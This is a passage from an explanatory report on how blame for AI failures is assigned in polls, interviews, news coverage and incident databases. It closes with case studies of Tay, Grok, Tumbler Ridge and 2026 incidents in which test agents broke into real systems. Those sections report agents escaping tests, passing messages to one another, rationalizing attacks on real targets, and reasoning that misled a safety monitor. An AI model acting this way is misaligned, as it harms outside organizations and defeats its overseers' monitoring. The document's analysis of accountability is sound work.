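How pollsters group the possible answers also affects the results. The British question combined the developer and the deployer in one answer, "the company that built and deployed the AI", so it cannot show how Britons would divide the blame between a pharmacy chain and its AI supplier. It also listed the engineers separately from their employer. If it had not mentioned them, some of the 14% who chose the engineers might have chosen the company.

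Rankings create a different problem because they record only the order of the parties, not how much responsibility people assign to each. In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% gave first place to the platform that carried the content, and the results appeared under the title *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content*. But another 32% ranked the platform second, and someone who ranked it second, or even fourth, could still think it bears a lot of responsibility.

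Reports of a survey can even change what its question was about. YouGov described its question as being about blame for wrong information. Research Live's *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests* described the same 54% as holding the company responsible for "making sure chatbots provide accurate information". That is a duty to prevent mistakes, and the chain could have fulfilled it perfectly and still had a mistake occur through bad luck. A pollster could test how much such wording matters by describing the same incident to randomly chosen groups and varying the questions and answer options.

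### Anger, forgiveness and the demand for regulation

*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), a Hong Kong Baptist University study based on an online survey of 705 people, mainly found that people can forgive a company and still want the government to step in. The study proposes that people first judge whether the company intended the harm, whether it is accountable, and whether its own negligence was the cause. These judgments lead to anger and empathy, which predict how far people forgive the company and how strongly they demand regulation of AI.

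In the pharmacy case, the son might accept the chain's apology and keep shopping there, but still want a law against chatbots that give advice on medicines. A company that measured only its reputation would conclude that the crisis was over and would not expect a new law.

The sequence is plausible and follows Weiner's theory, in which judgments about a cause produce emotions and emotions produce actions. But a survey that questions people only once cannot establish the order. To take just part of the sequence, suppose that judgments of negligence correlate with anger at 0.6, and anger correlates with the demand for regulation at 0.5 (both numbers are invented). If judgments of negligence lead to the demand for regulation only by causing anger, the correlation between those judgments and the demand should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

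The correlation between seeing negligence and wanting regulation would also be 0.3 if the causal order were reversed. People who already want regulation might get angry more easily at an AI company, and their anger might lead them to see negligence. The correlation is also 0.3 if anger causes both of the others, as critics of the Path Model might expect. A survey that found exactly 0.3 would therefore fit all three accounts equally well. General distrust of large companies could also raise all three measures.

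An experiment could show whether learning of a company's negligence makes people angrier, by randomly telling some people that the company had ignored warnings and others that it had tested its AI carefully. Whether that anger leads people to demand regulation is harder to test, because most things that make people angrier at a company also change their opinion of what it did. Questioning the same people several times, starting before an incident, would at least show whether the anger or the demand for regulation came first.

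### Why people blame the person who kept talking

Interviews can show how people reach their answers. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts over Zoom and showed them seven invented ChatGPT conversations. In one, the AI belittles a person who has had a bad day. In another, it wins three suspicious coin tosses in a row and collects a donation to an "AI welfare charity".

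In all seven cases, some participants blamed the human in the conversation, most often for not understanding the AI's limits or for continuing the conversation. "You can always just walk away," one said. Others said they would have switched to a different AI. Some thought the AI had behaved badly but found the exchange funny because the person had been so foolish.

This fits the Path Model's emphasis on prevention. The people in these conversations could see that the AI was misbehaving and could have closed the window. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a decongestant sees nothing unusual and has no reason to leave. That may be one reason interviewees criticized users so much, while only 3% of YouGov's respondents thought customers were most to blame. Another may be that interviewees could blame as many parties as they liked.

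Other participants blamed the programmers, reasoning that whatever an AI does must come from the people who made it. One described the AI as "looking out for its best interests" but still concluded that "it's a problem with the programmer". The same participant had earlier called the misuse of AI "a people problem".

The published poll figures on blame are not broken down by how much people use AI, but in the interviews, even people who did not use AI or knew little about it blamed programmers. Experienced users more often blamed the user for writing a poor prompt, perhaps because they had learned to get better answers by rewording their own prompts. If that pattern holds more widely, users may blame one another more as AI becomes more familiar.

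What the AI did also affected whom people blamed. When it advised a student to write a paper without logic or order, 25 of the 28 participants thought it had behaved badly, but they implicated the user and the programmer less than in any other case. Many supposed that the AI was broken, hacked or badly trained. When it bypassed a user and sent military advice to superior officers, participants talked much more about its intentions and independence, and one called it "he" and said it was trying to keep the team safe.

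The case most like the pharmacy's was a travel chatbot that invented a hotel inside a volcano. Only 15 participants called this bad behavior, partly because the user did not seem to be fooled. Banks counted 19 mentions of unintended falsehood and 7 of deception. Many people may therefore readily accept that a chatbot did not mean to mislead anyone. That would rule out malice in the pharmacy's case, but it would leave open whether the chain had tested the chatbot.

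Banks analyzed the interviews alone, and few conservatives agreed to take part. A study of 28 volunteers can show what reasons people give but not how common each reason is among the public.

### How AI professionals describe the machine

People who work with AI disagree about responsibility too. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times.

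Participants most often blamed the data. A salesman the researchers call Simon thought a computer was only as biased as the data people put into it. He also described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", built by so many people that nobody understood or answered for the whole. Divya agreed that responsibility was spread widely but thought only developers knew enough to remove the bias. Manish, a developer, objected to colleagues who said "data in, data out", because he thought they should not accept bad data in the first place.

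Manish has the stronger argument, at least about blame. Data can explain why a model gives a biased or false answer, but people chose the data and released the model.

Edward, a participant, put the responsibility on whoever applies the technology, describing AI as a mere collection of methods that a government could use to track dissidents or to count whales. In June 2025, 35% of Americans likewise called generative AI a neutral tool whose effects depend on its use, while 39% disagreed and 26% were unsure, according to Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*. Someone who considers the tool neutral has a reason to blame the user first, while someone who thinks it has built-in assumptions has a reason to blame the developer. Verasight did not ask about blame, so the poll cannot confirm that people make this connection.

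Anthis and colleagues found that people tend to place AI somewhere on a spectrum from tool to coworker. One participant dismissed the word "coworker" as a marketing ploy. Another, Paul, had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organization, which broke up without agreeing on any standards. Paul thought that an AI that follows orders cannot be the "bad guy" and that the blame belongs to whoever gave the order. Other committee members were frustrated that they could not make the AI into a moral agent. The committee could have set rules for developers and users without settling whether AI can be a moral agent.

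Raymond, who was more willing to see AI as a kind of being, wanted systems smart enough to say, "No, I'm not doing that." Otherwise, Raymond thought, a malicious person could use them to do enormous damage. Many chatbots now refuse some requests, which makes Paul's view harder to apply. When a chatbot carries out a harmful order, people can ask why it didn't refuse and whether its developer should have trained it to.

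## What press coverage and incident databases record

Most people learn about real AI failures from news reports, which often include a comment from the company involved. Researchers have used press archives, and databases built from them, to study what companies say and how reporters explain these failures.

### Company statements and the coverage that followed

Prahl and Goh (2021), in *'Rogue machines' and crisis communication*, compared 23 AI failures with the companies' statements and the resulting coverage. They concluded that several responses from existing crisis frameworks can work after an AI failure, while others tend not to. They also saw a new strategy emerging, with companies exploiting uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI.

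This strategy, which Jimenez Barreto and colleagues later tested, is called mirroring, or blaming users. A company can say, for example, that people fed its chatbot hostile instructions written to manipulate it. Because a chatbot's output depends on what people type, its maker can blame users more plausibly than a toaster manufacturer could after a fire. The claim is often partly true, but outsiders can't easily check how much of the failure it explains.

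The 23 cases cannot prove that any strategy worked, because companies decide what to say after seeing how bad the failure is. Suppose companies make excuses for 10 minor failures and apologize for 10 serious ones. Suppose also that the press is hostile in 3 of the minor cases and 7 of the serious ones, whatever the companies say. Excuses would appear to cut hostile coverage by more than half, although they had no effect. Companies that follow SCCT would create this pattern, since under SCCT, companies should apologize when the public holds them most responsible.

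The number of cases is also small. If companies had used five strategies equally often, each would have had only four or five cases, and one unusually severe scandal could have changed the ranking. Coverage can improve simply because reporters move on to another story. Newspapers may also print a company's explanation that their readers don't believe, so favorable coverage is weak evidence that the public blames the company less.

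### How rarely companies volunteer an explanation

Anyone can submit news reports about AI failures to the AI Incident Database, which its founders modeled on aviation accident databases. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry is not proof that the harm happened or that the AI caused it.

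*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, and many incidents harmed more than one group. "The public" here means people doing things they could not reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Many of the people in the database could not just stop talking to a badly behaved AI, as some of the people Banks interviewed thought users should.

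The same organization developed and deployed the AI system in almost 45% of incidents. In roughly another quarter, the developer and deployer were both known and were different organizations. Experiments and polls that treat the two as one company therefore fit many real incidents, but not those like the pharmacy case.

In 2023 the editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from an organization allegedly responsible for the AI. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, did not meet the database's own definition. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64, but that doesn't fit the 97% figure.) The other reports contained comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers.

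Some companies volunteered statements about their incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that these companies promised to learn and improve without explaining what they had learned or what they would do differently. After a security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center, the company behind it released its first "Field Incident Report" through the trade press. Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot was "missing the mark" when it generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis, but did not apologize. Microsoft published a blog post about its chatbot Tay.

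The count of five statements in 962 incidents suggests that companies seldom publish a useful account of a failure, or at least that such accounts seldom reach the database. It is weaker evidence that companies otherwise stayed silent. Reporters often ask them for comment, and the count would not include a company that wrote privately to the affected customers. Editors also started tagging years after many of the incidents.

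### Blaming the supplier or the customer

When companies answered journalists' questions, they often blamed somebody else. After Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said the articles came from another company, which had assured the publisher that humans wrote and edited them. In another incident, an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson said customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

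The publisher blamed its supplier, while the developer blamed its customers. In terms of the Path Model, the publisher was suggesting that it could not have foreseen the problem, and the developer was suggesting that somebody else had the capacity to prevent it. Both claims might be true, and each company could still be to blame. A magazine can check whether its authors exist, and a hospital's freedom to adjust an algorithm doesn't excuse the developer for overstating its accuracy.

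The pharmacy chain could use the publisher's defense by saying its AI supplier had promised safe answers. The chain's own testing would then matter as much as the promise. Richards and colleagues' examples show that companies use such defenses, but not how often the public accepts them.

### Why a known company did not mean more accountability

Richards and colleagues found that responses were not more common when everyone knew which company was responsible. The table shows approximate numbers calculated from their percentages.

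| Developer and deployer | Incidents | Incidents with a tagged response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organization | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Neither known | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| All other incidents | 439 | 18 | 4% |

The share for unknown parties is high even though unidentified culprits cannot issue official statements, because the responses came from someone other than the culprits. About 80% of these incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

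At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, AI-generated nude images of female students circulated among their classmates. Parents organized meetings, and the school promised to educate students about misuse. The police investigated but did not recover any images. State politicians committed to new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The incident's 21 tagged responses record people demanding accountability rather than the culprits accepting it.

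The difference almost disappears among incidents in which at least one party was known. Those with a single organization in charge had tagged responses about as often as the others. The data therefore support the claim that having one identifiable company does not bring more accountability, but they offer little support for the stronger suggestion that it brings less.

Legal pressure seems to have mattered more to the response than knowing whom to blame. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents with responses where users were harmed and one organization had both developed and deployed the AI. In three of them, authorities held the organization to account, using existing trading or data laws in at least two. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature.

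The victim's power may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published only a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organization. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative, and two such different incidents can't support a much stronger conclusion.

They also found no responses from the large developers in cases where another business had deployed the developer's language model. In the pharmacy case, reporters would probably call the chain, and the AI company might never have to explain its part. This would suit the AI company, and it fits the YouGov finding that most people blame the company using a chatbot.

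Forty-one of the incidents were Tesla crashes, which offer a test of Elish's crumple zone, since her account predicts that the driver will take the blame. But when a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked police car in California, journalists blamed the company. One journalist noted that this was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished product. The repetition probably helps explain why they blamed Tesla, because a third crash is harder to attribute to one driver's carelessness and suggests a fault that the company should have foreseen.

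### What a database built from news leaves out

The number of reports in an incident database is a poor measure of public outrage. An incident enters the database only if a reporter thinks it is worth a story and somebody submits that story. Reporters prefer surprising or controversial events, and almost all submissions to the AI Incident Database are in English. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, submitted hundreds of reports each. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when they found nothing new or ran out of time.

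Suppose a famous company's chatbot and an obscure company's each make 1,000 harmful mistakes. If reporters cover 5% of the famous company's mistakes and 0.5% of the obscure company's, a database built from press coverage will list 50 incidents for the first and 5 for the second. The famous company will look ten times as dangerous.

Selection can also distort the record of how companies behave. There would probably be a story if the pharmacy chain denied everything and the son went to a newspaper, but there might be none if the chain warned its customers the same day and paid the mother's costs. A database of news stories may therefore overrepresent evasive companies relative to those that dealt with a problem quickly.

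*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) examined 91,930 English-language articles on AI and found that only 19.1% mentioned any negative impact.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) later combined three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories automatically, supplied 6,129 of them. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC. Most of the difference between 962 and 9,001 comes from adding other sources, so it does not show that AI failures became nine times as common.

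The databases define incidents differently. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and it puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most forms of harm. That may be right for totals, but it does not help anyone compare companies that receive different amounts of press attention.

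*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 of the 1,365 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had discovered 95% of them, and the organizations' own monitoring had discovered only 24. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone outside noticed. The 95% therefore applies only to failures that became public, and it may be far too high for failures in general.

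### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues studied companies' silence about AI incidents using regulatory filings instead of press quotes. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI. The companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). In half of the cases, they did not disclose even the general type of risk before the incident or in their next filing.

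Company filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A faulty product can cost its maker money, while no particular person can claim compensation from the company for a less informed public.

These omissions may be legal and honest. Bad advice from a chatbot could put a customer in hospital and still be an incident too small to matter to investors in a giant company. The incidents also came from news-based databases, and the study had to leave out companies not registered with the commission. These included OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

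*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified responses from all kinds of organizations, using one news article for each of 9,705 database entries. Many responses did not fit an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, so the researchers added four categories, including "Avoidance & Denial". The new categories accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. They also cover lawsuits, product restrictions and financial measures, so their combined share does not show how often companies denied responsibility. The researchers did not check whether companies made the repairs they announced.

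### Rogue machines, glitches and hallucinations

The wording of a news story can suggest an explanation before the reader has seen any evidence. A chatbot that "goes rogue" seems to have acted of its own accord. A "glitch" sounds like a technical fault that nobody caused. "Hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements, suggests a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality.

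A headline's grammar also matters. "Chatbot gives woman dangerous drug advice" and "Pharmacy chain launched drug chatbot without testing it" could both accurately describe the same event. The first presents the chatbot as the only actor, while the second includes the information a reader needs to judge whether the chain was negligent.

The headline of an OECD monitor entry about incidents in 2026, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, presents the models as responsible. The AI-written summary below it attributes the models' entry into three organizations' systems to "misconfigured test environments". Someone who read only the headline might imagine machines breaking out, while someone who also read the summary might ask who had configured the tests.

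*AnthroScore* (2024) introduced an automatic measure of how human a text makes AI sound, and found that news headlines generally score higher than the abstracts of research papers. Verbs typical of the higher-scoring headlines included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". Verbs typical of the lower-scoring ones included "develop", "build" and "use", which presumably often describe what people do with AI.

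Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, media attention rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. The human-like qualities they ascribed to AI also appeared to change.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that experts who keep using human-like terms in public have no excuse, because they know how non-experts will understand them. One such term, "hallucination," once referred in image processing to output that was literally false but sometimes useful. The paper also cites the criticism that the word "bias" makes discrimination look like a technical glitch and hides its social causes.

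The criticism of "bias" seems stronger than the criticism of "hallucination". A reporter needs a short word for a chatbot's false statement, and "lie" would be worse because it implies an intention to deceive. But "error" would work in most stories, and it doesn't suggest that the chatbot has a mind.

It is less clear how much the wording affects readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites research by Petersen and Almor in which whether an AI was described as an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the AI and its creators. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI before and after reading realistic passages about it. Human-like wording in the passages had at most modest immediate effects.

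These results are compatible, because a word could change whom people blame for one accident without changing their general opinion of AI. Wu found that calling a crash "technical" did not significantly change how responsible people thought the company was, which is another reason not to expect too much from a single word. Years of similar headlines might have a larger effect, but an experiment with one short passage can't detect it.

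### Differences between countries and newspapers

Barassi's *AI Errors?* describes a study of 520 newspaper articles about errors by systems that profile people, such as facial recognition. The articles appeared in 15 German, French and British newspapers between February 2020 and February 2022. According to Patra's *Reporting AI Errors?*, journalists often compared the machines' errors to human ones with awe or fear, which left less room to discuss structural injustice and human rights. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues cite the same research as finding that journalists explained AI errors in different ways and assigned responsibility inconsistently. Readers' views of who is to blame may therefore depend partly on which newspaper they read.

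In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral each story seemed to teach. Their sample had 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American stories about AI more often had cautionary morals about risk, greed and exploitation, and less often had morals about innovation or cooperation.

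| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | About AI | About other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American news was more negative in general, but somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects. This is good evidence against the idea that its journalists are especially hostile to AI. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and that the gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for tone. The adjusted gap is harder to interpret. An article may be negative because its writer is worried about AI, and adjusting for tone then removes some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure.

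A news outlet's political leaning may affect which explanation of an incident its readers find familiar. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones gave most to AI's social, economic and environmental risks. When a chatbot does harm, regular readers of right-leaning outlets might think of malice sooner, and those of left-leaning outlets might think of a company cutting costs. However, the study did not examine readers, and it was limited to articles that were free to read online.

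## Four incidents and the explanations companies gave

Companies usually have to explain an AI failure before anyone outside has seen the evidence. In four prominent cases between 2016 and 2026, more evidence came out later, so each company's first explanation can be compared with it.

### Tay and the users who attacked it

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated the way young Americans talk online. Within a day it was praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities, and Microsoft took it offline. The company told reporters that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized in a blog post. He too described a coordinated attack, but he admitted that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

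There was good evidence of an attack. Users of the message board 4chan had encouraged one another to send Tay abusive messages, and some of its worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed. But Tay also gave offensive answers to ordinary questions, such as bringing up Hitler when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist.

Much of the press accepted that Twitter users had corrupted the chatbot. Critics thought Microsoft should have expected this, because harassment on Twitter was already notorious. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, argued that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed. In Microsoft's defense, Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse and that millions of people in China were using a similar chatbot without such trouble. Microsoft alone was at fault a week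 after the launch, when it accidentally put Tay back online during testing and the chatbot flooded its followers with repeated messages.

In a post about Tay, Lee blamed users, as is often noted, but also accepted responsibility for Microsoft's failure to prevent the attack. Under the Path Model, the users acted intentionally and Microsoft was careless, and both can deserve blame.

### Grok's unauthorized change and faulty update

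In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each question. The change instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

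The explanation was plausible, but outsiders could not check it because xAI did not name the employee. Critics pointed out that Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa. They also recalled that in February, an xAI executive had blamed another employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Even if one employee acted alone in May, xAI already had a warning that its staff could change the prompt without enough review, and blaming the employee does not explain why the company failed to prevent the change.

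On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. On July 12, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code outside the language model. For 16 hours, the update had made Grok more likely to echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI also published some of the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

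Under SCCT, a faulty update should attract less blame than a decision by managers. But this update contained sentences that somebody had written to change Grok's tone. Days earlier, Musk had announced that Grok had improved significantly, and xAI's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Critics therefore saw the posts as an extreme result of a change the company wanted. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed that users had manipulated Grok, citing a widely shared thread in which Grok was the first to post anything bigoted.

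xAI may well not have foreseen that its instructions would lead to praise of Hitler. That would rule out malice, but it wouldn't make the failure purely technical. Critics could make this argument partly because xAI had kept its promise in May to publish its prompts.

### Tumbler Ridge and the charge of failing to act

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, where the attacker also died. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

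OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said that reporting too many users could invade their privacy and cause other harm. Unlike Microsoft and xAI, OpenAI was defending a decision its own staff had made. The public debate was mainly about what the company did with what it knew, and less about why ChatGPT responded as it did.

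OpenAI soon told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. It had also found a second account the suspect had opened after the ban. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

The family of a girl who was badly wounded sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, and other families sued in California in April. They allege that OpenAI knew the suspect was planning violence and that its leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to warn the police. The British Columbia suit also alleges that ChatGPT helped with the planning. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and considered a referral, but not that it knew of a specific plan.

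The case for negligence is stronger than in most AI incidents because somebody had noticed the danger and discussed the obvious precaution. Hindsight may still make the decision look easier than it was. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and one of those users later kills someone (both numbers are invented). Reporting all 10,000 would give the police one real threat and 9,999 others to investigate. A referral also might not have prevented this shooting. Police already knew the family and had once taken guns from the home, then later returned them.

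### OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

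OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, and that the incident showed a need for better alignment, protection and monitoring. A week later, it added that the models had used four accounts on other services during the breach.

OpenAI published a much fuller account on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It also describes several opportunities to prevent the breach:

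- An internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access and leaving messages for one another in late May. The leaders of a later security response did not know how significant this was.
- In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed what it had found and resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents were online again.
- OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. They would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.
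- Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The August account also adds context to the claim of internal discovery by dating OpenAI's security alert to July 19, a week after the worst of the breach and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The August account does not show that the July one was false, and OpenAI had labeled its July findings preliminary. But someone who read only the July account would have had little reason to suspect that the company had missed warnings for weeks. Under the Path Model, those warnings should increase the blame on OpenAI because they show that it could have foreseen and prevented the danger.

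The August account also contains some of the best evidence for machine agency. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents questioned whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face but went ahead, while others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. The agents' choices help explain the breach, but OpenAI had trained the models, set them tasks they might not be able to solve and left its monitors off.

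### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its records of 141,006 test runs. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. In each test, Claude was asked to find hidden information on a simulated network and told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

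In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company attributed this to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", a firm called Irregular. It argued that Claude had taken real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.)

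Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had behaved best, but warned against concluding much from three cases.

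The same post contained evidence against its main conclusion. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. Anthropic conceded that how far the model went "fall[s] short of ideal behavior". A skeptical reader could already have asked whether Claude had made an honest mistake or had rationalized continuing.

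Anthropic also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. It said that it had found its own incidents through its own review, and that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out. The comparison makes Claude look better than OpenAI's models, but it may make Anthropic look worse than OpenAI, because a company that leaves a connection open has taken less care than one whose models had to break out.

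### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic wrote about the incidents again on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and on September 9, in a detailed assessment of the models' behavior. The table compares the three posts.

| | July 30 | August 31 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests | The leading explanation | A failure of operational security, but not the whole explanation | The immediate cause, without which the incidents would not have happened |
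| Testing partner | Shared a misunderstanding with Anthropic, and could have caught the problem, as Anthropic could | Ran the environment with the open connection | Built all four tests, including a newly discovered case |
| Anthropic's own security | Lacked checks and live monitoring; Anthropic would fix the problems as if it alone were responsible | Internal security did not contribute, but Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defense | Pre-release audits also failed to reveal the misalignment |
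| Models' behavior | Fell short of ideal, but the failure was more operational than one of alignment | Two alignment failures, on preliminary evidence | Misaligned, and more severe than the behavior Anthropic had reported before |

The August post seems to contradict itself about security. Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", but also that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how well Anthropic protects its own systems and the second is about how well it contained its tests. The first statement could still mislead a hurried reader, because Anthropic admitted in the same post that it had paid little attention to third-party tests during months of security work.

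The clearest change is in how Anthropic judged the models. In September it said that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that it was on the real internet, and had pursued its task recklessly. It also wrote that in July it had been too confident about what Claude believed, because its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

New experiments supported this. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

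Anthropic kept its explanation that the tests were misconfigured but changed its view of why Claude acted as it did once it was online. The company attributed its earlier error to limited analysis and a wish to disclose quickly. The posts do not show whether public criticism or the prospect of an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, also played a part.

The change in explanation from misconfiguration to misalignment arguably moved responsibility toward Anthropic, because Irregular built the tests but Anthropic trained the models. Readers might instead take it as shifting blame from people to the machine. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, but it released a version without them that its employees found more usable. In September, it said that leaving out those exercises was a mistake that had probably contributed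 to the model's unusual misalignment.

### What "no concealment" covers

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. This counts against the most alarming version of machine agency, in which an AI pursues a secret goal and hides what it has done. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no coordination between agents.

The finding does not establish that Claude's stated reasons were candid. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterward, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements did not match its internal state. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitor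 flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

The finding also does not cover an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended limits in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to TechSpot, the incident involved fake identities, but AISI found no real-world harm from it.

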